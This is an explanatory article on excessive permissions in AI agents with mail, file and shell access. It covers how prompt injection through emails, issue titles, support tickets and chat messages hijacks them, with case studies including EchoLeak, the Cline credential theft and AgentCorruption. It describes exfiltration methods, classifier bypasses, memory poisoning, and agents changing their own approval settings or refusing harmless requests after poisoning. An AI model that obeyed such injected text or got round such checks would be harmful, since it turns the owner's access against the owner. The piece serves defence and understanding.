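# Excessive permissions in deployed AI agents with email, file and shell access: how they are compromised and why they persist

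## What access are AI agents given, and when is it too much?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can call tools and act over several steps. People use agents to sort email, write and test code, make bookings and manage servers. To do this, an agent needs some of its user's access, such as a mailbox login, a folder of files or a command line. Under least privilege, an old rule in computer security, a program or person should have only the access its task needs. An agent with more than that has excessive permissions. Many agents in daily use have far more, keep it at all times and use it with little human approval.

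### How an agent works

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. The software around the model passes on the request with a description of each tool, which is a function the agent can call, such as searching mail or writing a file. The model outputs a request to search the mailbox. The software runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model processes next. The model then requests the full messages, followed by a write to disk. The loop ends when the model has no further tools to call.

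The software also holds the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) for the user's accounts and presents them whenever a tool needs them. A mail server usually cannot distinguish a search by the agent from one the user ran by hand. Many agents also have memory, which consists of notes that the software saves in one session and feeds into later ones.

The model receives the request, the tool descriptions, the saved notes and the tools' output as one stream of text. Some of this is untrusted content, which means any text or image that an outsider can write or alter and the agent may read, such as an incoming email. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads. How much harm it can do depends heavily on what the agent can access.

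### A mailbox, a file system and a shell

Users normally connect a mailbox by approving a consent screen. The mail service then issues a token, a string of characters that stands in for the password. The token's scope determines what the agent can do. A read-only scope lets it search and read every message in the account, including old ones. Since other services send password-reset links by email, read access alone can expose the user's other accounts. A wider scope lets the agent send mail in the user's name or delete messages.

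File access can cover one project folder or the user's entire home directory. An agent with access to the entire home directory can read, overwrite or delete contracts and tax records, and open the folders where other programs keep their settings and saved logins.

Shell access lets an agent run operating-system commands with the rights of the account it runs under. Unlike a mail tool, which only handles mail, a shell has no predefined list of uses and can run any program that the machine has or can download.

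In most setups, an agent with shell access can also reach the files and the mailbox. Ordinary commands can read, write and delete files within the limits of the account. Credentials are often stored in files, in the computer's password store or in environment variables, which are settings that running programs can read. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026), a review of 100 agents, points out that an ordinary user session can reach the password store, environment variables and live login tokens without administrator rights. An agent given a shell but no mail tool may therefore still be able to reach the mailbox if a mail token is stored on the same machine. A shell gives less access if the tokens are kept on another machine, or if the owner runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can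 reach.

### When access exceeds the task

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, calls the problem excessive agency. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes three root causes, which can occur together.

Excessive functionality means that the agent has tools it does not need. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents from a repository might pick a ready-made extension that can also modify and delete them. Excessive permissions means that the account a tool uses can do more than the tool needs, as when an extension that should only read from a database logs in with an account that can also insert, change and delete records. Excessive autonomy means that the agent can take serious actions without any check, such as deleting a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

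OWASP applies all three to a personal assistant whose job is to summarise incoming mail. The developer has chosen a mail extension that can send as well as read. A hostile email arrives with injected instructions that lead the agent to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The attack would fail if the extension had no send function, if its token were read-only, or if the user had to press "send" on every draft. Each of these fixes is enough here because the assistant has only one way to get data out. If it could also run shell commands, it could still read the inbox with a read-only mail token and send the contents somewhere by other means. OWASP therefore advises developers to avoid open-ended tools where they can. An application that needs to write output to a file should get a tool that only writes files, since one that runs shell commands can run every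 other command too.

OWASP's definition of excessive access applies regardless of what causes the model to malfunction. A badly worded request or a weak model can cause the same deletion as a hostile email.

An agent has too much access when it can do more than its task requires, but its task can change with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs and an outsider can check the code to see whether it needs them. In their agent example, a developer tells a browser agent to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Under least privilege, the agent could open that issue and write in the comment box, but could not access anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the developer then asks for a summary of the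 same issue, the correct permissions change. Someone or something has to work out the new permissions from a plain-language request, when the agent may already have read untrusted content.

Christodorescu and colleagues regard this as an open research problem. In practice, most owners avoid the problem by granting standing access broad enough for anything they might ask later. Such an agent has more access than its current task needs, even if each permission was granted for a good reason.

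### OpenClaw, a personal agent with the run of a computer

OpenClaw is free, open-source software that turns a computer into the home of a personal agent. Peter Steinberger developed it, originally as ClawdBot. It sends emails, reads messages, orders tickets and makes restaurant reservations, as Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, described it in February 2026, a few weeks into its sudden popularity. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, date its public release to November 2025 and count more than 330,000 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site. (Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than they measure installations.)

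The centre of an installation is the gateway, a single long-running process. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, it holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage, so the owner can write to the agent from a phone. Other devices can also connect to the gateway, each with a list of the commands it offers. When a message comes in, the gateway passes it to the part of the software that runs the loop, which calls a language model and carries out the resulting tool calls. The owner can choose the model from several companies' products. The model may run in a distant data centre, but the commands run on the owner's computer, where Wang and colleagues list the files, terminal, web browser and operating system functions as within the agent's reach.

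OpenClaw stores its memory on the same machine, much of it in plain text files. The memory holds recent conversations and, for the longer term, the owner's preferences and accumulated knowledge. Owners can also install skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what the agent does. OpenClaw selects and combines skills without being told to. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Goldman that people can give the agent more authority than they realise, and that access also makes such systems interesting to use.

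A timer or a message can start the agent's loop. Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* describes agents that send a briefing each morning, watch the inbox and suggest drafts, and monitor calendars, wallets and websites for changes. This works best on a machine that is always on, and many enthusiasts have bought a Mac mini for the purpose. The agent therefore also reads new mail and web pages at hours when nobody is there to notice what it does next.

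According to OpenClaw's security guidance, the software is designed for one trusted operator per gateway and is not a barrier between mutually hostile people who share an agent. Its documentation states that, by default, shell commands run on the host computer without a sandbox or approval prompts, which ask a person to confirm an action first.

Not everyone can talk to the agent. The owner is the person who configures and controls it, and anyone else who can send it messages is a non-owner. On most channels, the agent replies to a stranger's message with a pairing code and does not process the message. In group chats, it answers only in groups the owner has approved. OpenClaw's *Security* lists exceptions, including a few workplace channels that trust every member of the workspace. These rules screen only the senders of chat messages, so a stranger can still write an email that arrives in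 the connected inbox or a page that the agent opens in the browser.

Other kinds of agent combine these permissions differently. A coding agent typically works in a developer's terminal, with access to a shell and the project's source code. It may have no email access, but Neelou and colleagues observe that the workstation often holds keys to cloud accounts, code repositories and package registries, so a hijacked coding agent can reach software that other people run. An office assistant inside a company's mail and document suite normally has no shell. It works with the employee's own permissions, and its access is excessive because it can see every document the employee could open, including files that colleagues shared too widely and forgot about. The suite's existing access rules limit the assistant to some degree, whereas OpenClaw on a home computer has no such rules.

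### How common is broad access?

In AIRQ, a review published on 3 June 2026, Neelou and colleagues assessed 100 production agents in ten classes, from chatbots to agents that manage servers. They found that 98 combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta. They judged only 11 both highly capable and well defended, and put 40 in a group with a large attack surface and weak defences. Coding agents and "computer agents", which operate a whole desktop as OpenClaw does, had the widest exposure and the weakest protection. Office assistants were among the best defended.

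The scoring rules in Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* base the 100 agents' scores on documented default settings and public evidence, not on test attacks. One of the three scores, blast radius, measures how much damage a compromised agent could do. The assessors grade six kinds of access from 0 to 4, and three of these scales correspond closely to the permissions described above.

| Grade | Running commands | Files | Credentials |
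|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None |
| 1 | Sandboxed interpreter | Read-only, limited folders | Sensitive variables filtered out |
| 2 | Shell limited to a working folder | Read and write within a project | Some passed through |
| 3 | Full shell with the user's rights | Read and write across the home directory | API keys, tokens, environment variables |
| 4 | Administrator rights, or a demonstrated route to them | Whole system, including credential stores | SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser profiles |

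Running commands and network access each count for 20% of the total. Files, credentials, autonomous action and the ability to deploy software count for 15% each. Consider an agent with an ordinary user's full shell (graded 3), the whole home directory (3), largely open network access (3) and access to the user's SSH keys, which can be used to log in to other computers (4). It scores about 5.6 out of 10, which is in AIRQ's high-risk band, even if it gets no points for acting on its own or deploying software.

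Some of the headline findings depend heavily on how the scores are calculated. Neelou and colleagues report that tool execution alone explains 76% of the variation in blast radius, but running commands makes up a fifth of the blast-radius score, so a strong link was close to guaranteed. Any agent with the trifecta gets an attack-surface score of at least 4.8 out of 10, and a score below 5 counts as low. The review rates 49 of the 100 agents as low, and at most two of the 100 lack the trifecta, so at least 47 of the "low" agents must score between 4.8 and 5. The defence scores give little or no credit for controls that a vendor has built but never documented, or that the customer has to switch on, so a careful buyer may be running something safer than the version AIRQ scored.

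The figures also come from a vendor. All three of the review's lead authors list Adversa AI, a company that secures AI agents, among their affiliations, and Adversa AI says on its website that it leads the project. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) presents the review as the work of independent researchers, and contributors from the US standards agency NIST, OWASP, Cisco and other organisations did take part. The 98% figure is probably the most reliable, because a reader can check from public documentation whether a product reads outside content, holds private data and can send something out. The 11% figure depends much more on the scoring rules.

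Surveys also describe what organisations let their agents do. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported in October on a poll of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said that AI in their organisation now decides and acts in cases that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Eighty-four per cent said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Sixty-two per cent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before putting the right safeguards in place.

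This survey also comes from a vendor, Illumio, which sells software that divides networks into sealed-off segments. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives a more detailed account, in which 26% of respondents said an AI agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval, and 24% said AI had accessed data it should not have reached. Twenty-nine per cent were comfortable letting AI deploy code changes unsupervised, and 26% were comfortable letting it grant and revoke access permissions unsupervised, which would give AI control over the limits meant to contain it. Although 69% agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, only 25% named an explicit definition of permitted actions as one of their two main controls.

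The 70% figure covers AI in general and any decision that once needed sign-off, however small, so a company that stopped reviewing automatic ticket replies would count the same as one that gave an agent access to its production servers. It does not mean that 70% of organisations have dropped human approval altogether. The audit figure is harder to dismiss, because respondents have little reason to understate their own oversight.

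Other polls also found that autonomy is widespread, but they differ on whether it is growing. In November, *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered a separate survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half of whom said their AI can act on its own. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reported on surveys run by the technology news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, the share that let some changes go live on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Such a large fall in one month may partly reflect who happened to answer, and 56% is still a majority.

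## How can text that an agent reads make it act against its owner?

An outsider can misuse an agent's access by placing text where the agent will read it, such as in an email, a shared document or a comment on a web page. The model may treat that text as an instruction, and the software around the model then carries out the resulting tool calls with the owner's permissions. This can work without stealing a password or finding a flaw in the operating system.

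### From an email to a tool call

Suppose an owner asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail, and one of the messages comes from an attacker. The software adds each message to the same sequence of text as the developer's instructions and the owner's request. The model then extends that sequence piece by piece, based on everything before it. If the attacker's text makes forwarding the messages a likely next step, the model outputs a forwarding request in the same format as any other tool call. The software cannot reliably determine which part of the input led to the request, so it carries out the request with the owner's credentials, as it would any other.

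The software labels each piece of text with a role, such as user or tool, and developers train models to give some roles more weight than others. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system messages first for its models, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool output. A model that always followed this order would treat the attacker's email only as material to summarise. But training gives the model only a tendency to follow it. Nothing outside the model enforces the order, whereas an operating system blocks ordinary users from an administrator's files.

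Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much these markers affect a model internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five different roles and trained simple classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the wording never changed, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. They then placed users' messages from real conversations inside the markers for tool output. The style of the text had a much stronger effect than the markers. In all four models, the classifiers still gave an average probability of 76–88% that the words came from the user, and at most 20% that they were tool output.

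The same measure predicted whether attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, 2% succeeded in the group where the injected command registered least as user text, and 70% in the group where it registered most. This correlation could have other causes, so Ye and colleagues also varied the style directly. When they rephrased attacks written to resemble a model's own reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic wording, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They examined internal activity only in models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may distinguish the roles better.

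Making the model ignore every instruction that does not come from the owner would remove much of an agent's value, as Christodorescu and colleagues explain. An agent summarising a GitLab issue may find that it depends on a second issue and reasonably summarise both. Tool descriptions and skills are also outside instructions, and the agent could not use the tools without them. A useful instruction differs from an attack in where it came from and how far it changes the task.

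Web browsers have a comparable problem because most pages load code from other sites. Browsers control which scripts a page can load and limit the data each script can read. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, these controls depend on reliable information about an instruction's origin and a firm barrier around what it can affect, and agents lack both.

### The confused deputy

In computer security, a program that someone induces to misuse its authority is called a confused deputy, a term older than AI agents. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records.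 One user named the billing file as the destination. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, and the company lost its billing information.

The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and it had no way to specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to choose between the two. Hardy preferred a system built on capabilities, each of which identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. The user could then no longer direct the compiler to a file just by typing its name.

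An agent that reads mail has its owner's authority over the mailbox, but it also processes text from people who have no such authority. Hardy's solution is difficult to apply here. In the compiler, separate parts of the code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model has no such separate parts, and a single tool call can depend on the owner's request, a saved note and several emails at once.

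David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. According to the post, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The post recommends giving a model that processes text from some party only that party's privileges, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger has no right to search the owner's inbox, so an agent reading a stranger's email would lose that right too. This conflicts with a common reason for having an agent read mail, which is to act on what people write.

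### Testing the lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) gives owners a simpler test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. To steal data, an attacker needs an agent with all three parts of the trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate outward. If the agent has no private data, there is nothing worth stealing. If it never reads untrusted content, the attacker cannot reach the model through what it reads. If it cannot communicate outward, a hostile instruction may still make it collect the data, but not send it out.

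This works only if the owner completely removes one of the three parts of the trifecta, which can be difficult. A web address can contain text, so an agent can send out data by requesting a page, loading an image or giving the user a link to click. Untrusted content can also arrive in calendar invitations, attachments and shared documents. Willison reports that vendors usually fixed such flaws by closing the outward channel, but owners can open a new one when they combine tools from different makers. A mail reader and a web tool may each be safe alone, but an agent with both has all three parts.

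The trifecta is a test for data theft, and attackers may have other aims. To destroy files, an attacker needs only a way to reach the model and an agent with a tool that can delete them. In Hardy's case, no data left Tymshare's computer. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated an attack in which the agent assembled a script from steps that each looked harmless. When the script ran, it used up the computer's resources and disrupted its service. Cutting off outward communication would not prevent such damage if the instructions had already reached the agent.

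Hostile text can also make an agent harm its owner without stealing or destroying data. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a demonstration on Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's automated attacker placed a hostile email in a test inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The attack required an agent that could send messages, but a filter that looked only for leaked data would not have stopped it, because the letter contained no secrets and went to someone the user might well write to.

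OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a broader test that also covers these cases. An attacker needs a way to influence the agent (a source) and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context (a sink). Sending data to a stranger and deleting a folder are both sinks. An owner who wants to prevent damage as well as theft therefore has to check every tool that can change something.

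### The mailbox example, one permission at a time

OWASP's mail assistant, which can summarise and send messages, shows what each permission contributes. In OWASP's version, sending is the only way to get data out. Many real assistants can do more, so suppose this one can also delete messages and include working links and images in its summaries. It has no shell or other tools.

With all of these permissions, one hostile email can cause five kinds of harm. The agent can email private messages to the attacker, put private text into a web address in the summary, write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name, delete mail, or give the owner a false summary. The table shows how each change the owner could make, on its own, affects each harm.

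| Harm | Read-only mail access | No outward links or images | Owner approves each send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing private messages to the attacker | Stops | Remains | Stops if the owner spots it |
| Leaking data through a link or image | Remains | Stops | Remains |
| Writing to contacts in the owner's name | Stops | Remains | Stops if the owner spots it |
| Deleting mail | Stops | Remains | Remains |
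| Giving a false summary | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Read-only access prevents the most harm because the mail service blocks all sending and deleting, regardless of what the model outputs. The agent can still read every message, so a link or image in its summary could carry private text to an outside server.

Blocking outward links and images closes only that route, so an attacker can still use email. If the owner also limits access to read-only, this assistant has no way to send data out, and the owner no longer needs to approve drafts because the assistant cannot send them.

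If the owner must approve each message before it is sent, the assistant can still be used for sending messages, but the protection depends on the owner noticing the harmful ones. An owner who reads the address and the text can stop a message to a stranger, but a plausible message to a colleague is harder to catch, especially if the owner had asked for a reply to that colleague. Approval for sending doesn't prevent deletion, which needs its own check.

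OWASP adds that limiting how many emails the assistant can send would reduce the damage. A limit gives the owner time to notice bulk theft, but it helps much less if the first message contains a password-reset link.

None of these changes prevents a false summary, because the agent must read the hostile email to summarise it. Deng and colleagues showed that text in a retrieved web page could make OpenClaw output a string chosen by the attacker instead of doing the user's task. A false summary does less harm than a stolen inbox, but it can still matter if it leads the owner to pay an invoice.

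### How one message can affect later sessions

In the mailbox example, the attack ends when the agent finishes the task. An attack can last much longer if the agent has memory, because hostile text may lead the model to save a note that looks in later sessions like the agent's own record of the owner's wishes. Deleting the original email does not remove the note.

Deng and colleagues planted a false rule in OpenClaw's memory, and the agent refused harmless requests in later sessions. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a more damaging attack on ChatGPT's Mac app. Instructions from an untrusted document or website entered the app's memory and caused it to keep sending the user's conversations to an attacker's server.

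Memory also makes the lethal trifecta harder to apply. An owner might let an agent browse the web in one session without access to private files, and open those files in another session without web browsing. Each session may look safe on its own, but if both share a memory that the agent can write to, instructions from a web page can reach the session with the files. If that session can also send data out, the trifecta is complete. The owner would need to keep the memories separate or treat anything saved while browsing as untrusted.

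Some agents can also edit the files that control them. An instruction file affects the model much as a saved note does, but a settings file can do more because the software uses it to decide what the agent may do. Christodorescu and colleagues report that Amp, a coding agent, could change its own settings file. An injected instruction could make Amp add commands to the list it ran without asking, so the approval prompt no longer protected the developer. They recommend that the agent be unable to change such files and that a person approve any change.

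One suggestion for protecting memory is that the agent proposes a note and the user decides whether to save it. This works best when the user can see where the note came from, because nothing in a sentence such as "the user prefers reports in PDF" shows whether it came from the user or from a web page.

### What filters and training can achieve

David C argues by comparison with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old form of attack. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types text into a field on a website, and the database runs part of it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database never runs that text as a command.

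Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted content. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it may lead security staff to expect a similar fix. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers try to add that distinction through training and special markers, but David C concludes that there is "a good chance" they will never prevent prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. Organisations should therefore reduce both the likelihood and impact of an attack, and some may have to decide that a language model is unsuitable for a particular job.

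A filter can block a known phrase, but an attacker can word the same request in countless other ways. OpenAI reports that filters on an agent's inputs do not usually catch more developed attacks, which resemble scams that target people. A filter often lacks the context to tell whether a message is deceptive. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he regards 95% as a failing grade in web security.

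Christodorescu and colleagues make a similar point about a control that works 99% of the time. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. Repeating an attack that the model reliably resists may never work, while an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 100 attempts.

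Developers nevertheless report substantial progress. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on simple tasks in which more and less trusted instructions conflicted and a short program could grade the response. On one test of conflicts between developers' and users' messages, its score rose from 0.76 to 0.91. It also became more resistant to prompt injection on two benchmarks. However, a score for how much people or graders preferred its answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

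To protect Atlas, OpenAI trained another model to search for attacks, tested them in a simulator and retrained the agent on those that worked. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that most of the data-theft attempts it knew of against ChatGPT failed because safety training made the model refuse. Anthropic reported record resistance for its Mythos 5 model on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports an even better result for Opus 5, and no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios.

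Attacks may rarely succeed in tests because the model recognises that the text comes from an untrusted source, which should also protect it against new attacks, or because it recognises attacks that resemble its training examples. Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly recognise familiar attacks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) is consistent with this. It describes a case in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times over. However, OpenAI found that its training on instruction conflicts also helped against attacks and situations that were not in the training data. This is evidence that models can learn something more general, but not that they always do.

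David C's argument also does not rule out improvement. Models predict tokens, but that does not prove that training can never make them separate instructions from data reliably, and he claims only a good chance of being right. Ye and colleagues treat a clean internal separation as an open research question. For now, developers' tests show that many attacks fail, but they do not guarantee that all will. In June, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that OWASP's Ariel Fogel still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

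OpenAI's position is closer to David C's than its test results might suggest. It wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely to ever be fully solved, and it compares an agent to a customer service worker whom some customers will deceive. A company trains such workers but also limits the refunds they can give. ChatGPT has a similar safeguard that tries to detect when the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, then blocks the transfer or asks the user. OpenAI also advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites when the task doesn't require an account.

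## Which deployed agents have been hijacked through content they read?

Researchers and attackers have used hostile text to take control of agents in several commercial products. Most documented cases are demonstrations by researchers, who told the vendor before going public. The clearest real attack was on Cline, a coding tool, in early 2026. It ended with an outsider publishing an unauthorised version of the software.

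### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office suite. When an employee asks it a question, software searches the employee's data for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, from the United Nations University, lists emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations among the data Copilot can reach. The searchable data therefore includes emails from strangers as well as the company's internal documents.

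In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could exploit Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email, in an attack they named EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack could extract any data in Copilot's context, which is the text the model was processing at the time. Security researchers call it a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to click a link or download a file.

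Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which the model embeds private data in the address of a link. The basic version requires the user to click the link, but EchoLeak did not.

Microsoft already had defences against both the hostile email and the outgoing link. *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes a chain of bypasses that evaded a classifier meant to detect injected instructions and then got around the removal of links from Copilot's answers. The exploit was a demonstration on a live product, although the case study's title calls it "real-world". SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, and gives its severity as 9.3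 out of 10. Microsoft was well placed to check because it runs Copilot's servers, but it also had an interest in finding no attacks.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on those servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, and Information Security Buzz says users did not need to do anything.

This attack worked without Copilot needing permission to send email, because Copilot had wide read access and its answer could carry data to an outside server. In OWASP's mailbox example, this leak would remain even if the owner made the assistant read-only.

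### Cline: from an issue title to stolen publishing credentials

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install in their code editors, and the company has announced 5 million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a second agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to give a first response to issues (the bug reports and requests people post on the project's GitHub page). *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, describes what went wrong.

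The new agent started automatically whenever someone opened an issue, which anyone with a GitHub account could do. It could read and edit files, use the web and run shell commands. The software inserted the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt, so the agent received text from strangers along with the maintainers' instructions. When Khan tested this on a copy of the project, the agent carried out the injected instructions in every attempt.

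The maintainers had restricted the agent's GitHub token, and the only secret the agent could reach directly was the key for using Claude. However, the agent ran on the same automation service that built Cline's releases, and its job shared a cache (files saved to make later jobs run faster) with the job that published a test version every night. Anyone who could run commands in the agent's job could plant altered files for the publishing job, which held the credentials for publishing Cline.

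Those credentials were meant for nightly test versions, but they could also publish an update to every user. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a publishing token to the publisher, not to one product. The npm registry, which distributes Cline's command-line version, ties its token to a package, and Cline used the same package for test and finished versions.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private channel and by email, later contacted a Cline developer and the chief executive, and tried the security address again. After more than five weeks without a substantive reply, Khan published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day, within 30 minutes according to AgentWiki, an online knowledge base. It also stopped the release jobs from using the cache and believed it had replaced its credentials.

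Someone else had already attacked Cline's release process. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release jobs failed in a way that matched the traces of Khan's own public tool for tampering with caches. On 10 February, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to hold working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked every old token, but it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool.

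The only change Cline found was an added script that installed OpenClaw, which is legitimate software, on the user's computer. The altered version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to AgentWiki, which cites the security firm Snyk. Automated systems also download packages, so fewer people may have been affected. The attacker could have used the same token to distribute a program that stole passwords.

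The evidence that the token was stolen through the agent is strong but not conclusive. Khan called the issue agent the most obvious way in but did not claim proof. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a later investigation, concluded that the attacker had found Khan's test before Khan published it and had used the same flaw to steal the credentials. Cline confirmed the theft and the unauthorised release, so this case is much better evidence of real harm than a laboratory test.

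Cline told Khan that production releases had needed a maintainer's approval, which reduced its exposure. That check applied only to Cline's own release process, and the attacker held a valid token and could publish to npm without going through it.

### Support tickets that reach private data

Support tickets, like issue trackers, let strangers send text to a company. AgentWiki's *The Lethal Trifecta* describes a demonstration involving Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Supabase, a database service. An attacker submitted a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When the agent processed the ticket, it copied a private table of access tokens into the support thread, where the attacker could read them.

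The agent connected to the database with a key that bypassed the rules on which rows each user may see. It could also write to tickets, which served as the outward channel, the third part of the trifecta. An owner who looked only for emails or contact with unfamiliar servers would have missed it. AgentWiki's account is second-hand and mentions no change by either vendor, so it is weaker evidence than Khan's report.

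*AgentFlayer*, from the AI agent security company Zenity, reports similar demonstrations on other products. Zenity attacked Cursor through automated tickets in Jira, a project tracker, and extracted credentials from the developer's environment. In another simulation, its researchers hijacked ChatGPT sessions using only a person's email address, and could then reach the victim's Google Drive and alter the agent's memory. These demonstrations show that the problem isn't limited to one badly configured product, but they don't show how often such attacks would work.

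### AgentCorruption: a default role shared by every agent

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) on which companies run their own agents. On 8 October 2026, Zenity's researchers published a chain of attacks they called AgentCorruption. Starting with a chat message to one agent, an attacker could take control of every AgentCore agent in the same AWS account and region.

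In *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), the researchers built a simple agent with a ready-made tool for web requests and asked it in the chat to fetch its own cloud credentials and send them to their server. The agent did so, as did a version with a shell tool. The request was a direct message from someone other than the agent's owner, not an instruction hidden in a document. Anyone can send such a message to a support chatbot on a company's website.

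AWS ran each agent in its own small virtual machine, a strong kind of sandbox. Inside the machine, a local service issued temporary credentials for the agent's role, the set of permissions that AWS attaches to a program. The credentials also worked on the researchers' own computer, so the researchers no longer needed the agent after the first message. What they could do with the credentials depended entirely on the role.

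The default role was not limited to the agent that used it. With its permissions, the researchers could:

- list the other agents in the region and download their program code
- start internal agents that the company had never meant to make public
- read other users' private conversations and change agents' memories
- retrieve keys for connected services.

The memory access could outlast the stolen credentials, which expired after some hours. The researchers added notes to other agents' long-term memory that told them to fetch instructions from an outside address before each answer. An employee would have gone on using what looked like the company's normal assistant. Poisoned memory also features among four findings from about ten days in July 2026 that Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, presents as one pattern and not as isolated bugs. (Another of the four, a flaw in Anthropic's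 Claude for Chrome, let a second browser extension trigger the agent and did not depend on hostile content.)

Zenity's findings were demonstrations, and Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reports no known exploitation. In February 2026, AWS made newly deployed agents use a version of the credential service that requires an extra step, so a simple web request no longer obtains credentials. Zenity had reported the broad role on 12 January but found it unchanged on 22 June, more than five months later. By 29 September, AWS had removed the role's permissions to start other agents, read private conversations and retrieve stored secrets.

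AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (Eswar, 2026) reports that AWS considers access to the role's credentials documented and expected. AWS advises customers to follow least privilege and to give an agent no more privileges than the person who invokes it, which is close to the rule that the NCSC's David C recommends. Under that rule, a public chatbot would have only the privileges of a stranger, but AWS's own default role was far broader.

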